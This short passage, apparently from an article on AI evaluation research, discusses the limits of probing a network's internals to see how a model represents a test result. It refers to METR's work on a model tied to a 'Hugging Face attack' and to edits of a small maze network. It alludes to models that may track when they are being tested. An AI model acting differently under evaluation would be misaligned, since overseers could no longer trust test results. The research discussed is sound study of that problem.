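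Such an experiment requires access to the network, which METR did not have for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A negative result would also be hard to interpret. Mini and colleagues' edits missed some of the ways a 3.5-million-parameter network tracked a piece of cheese, and a large language model may represent a test result in many more places.
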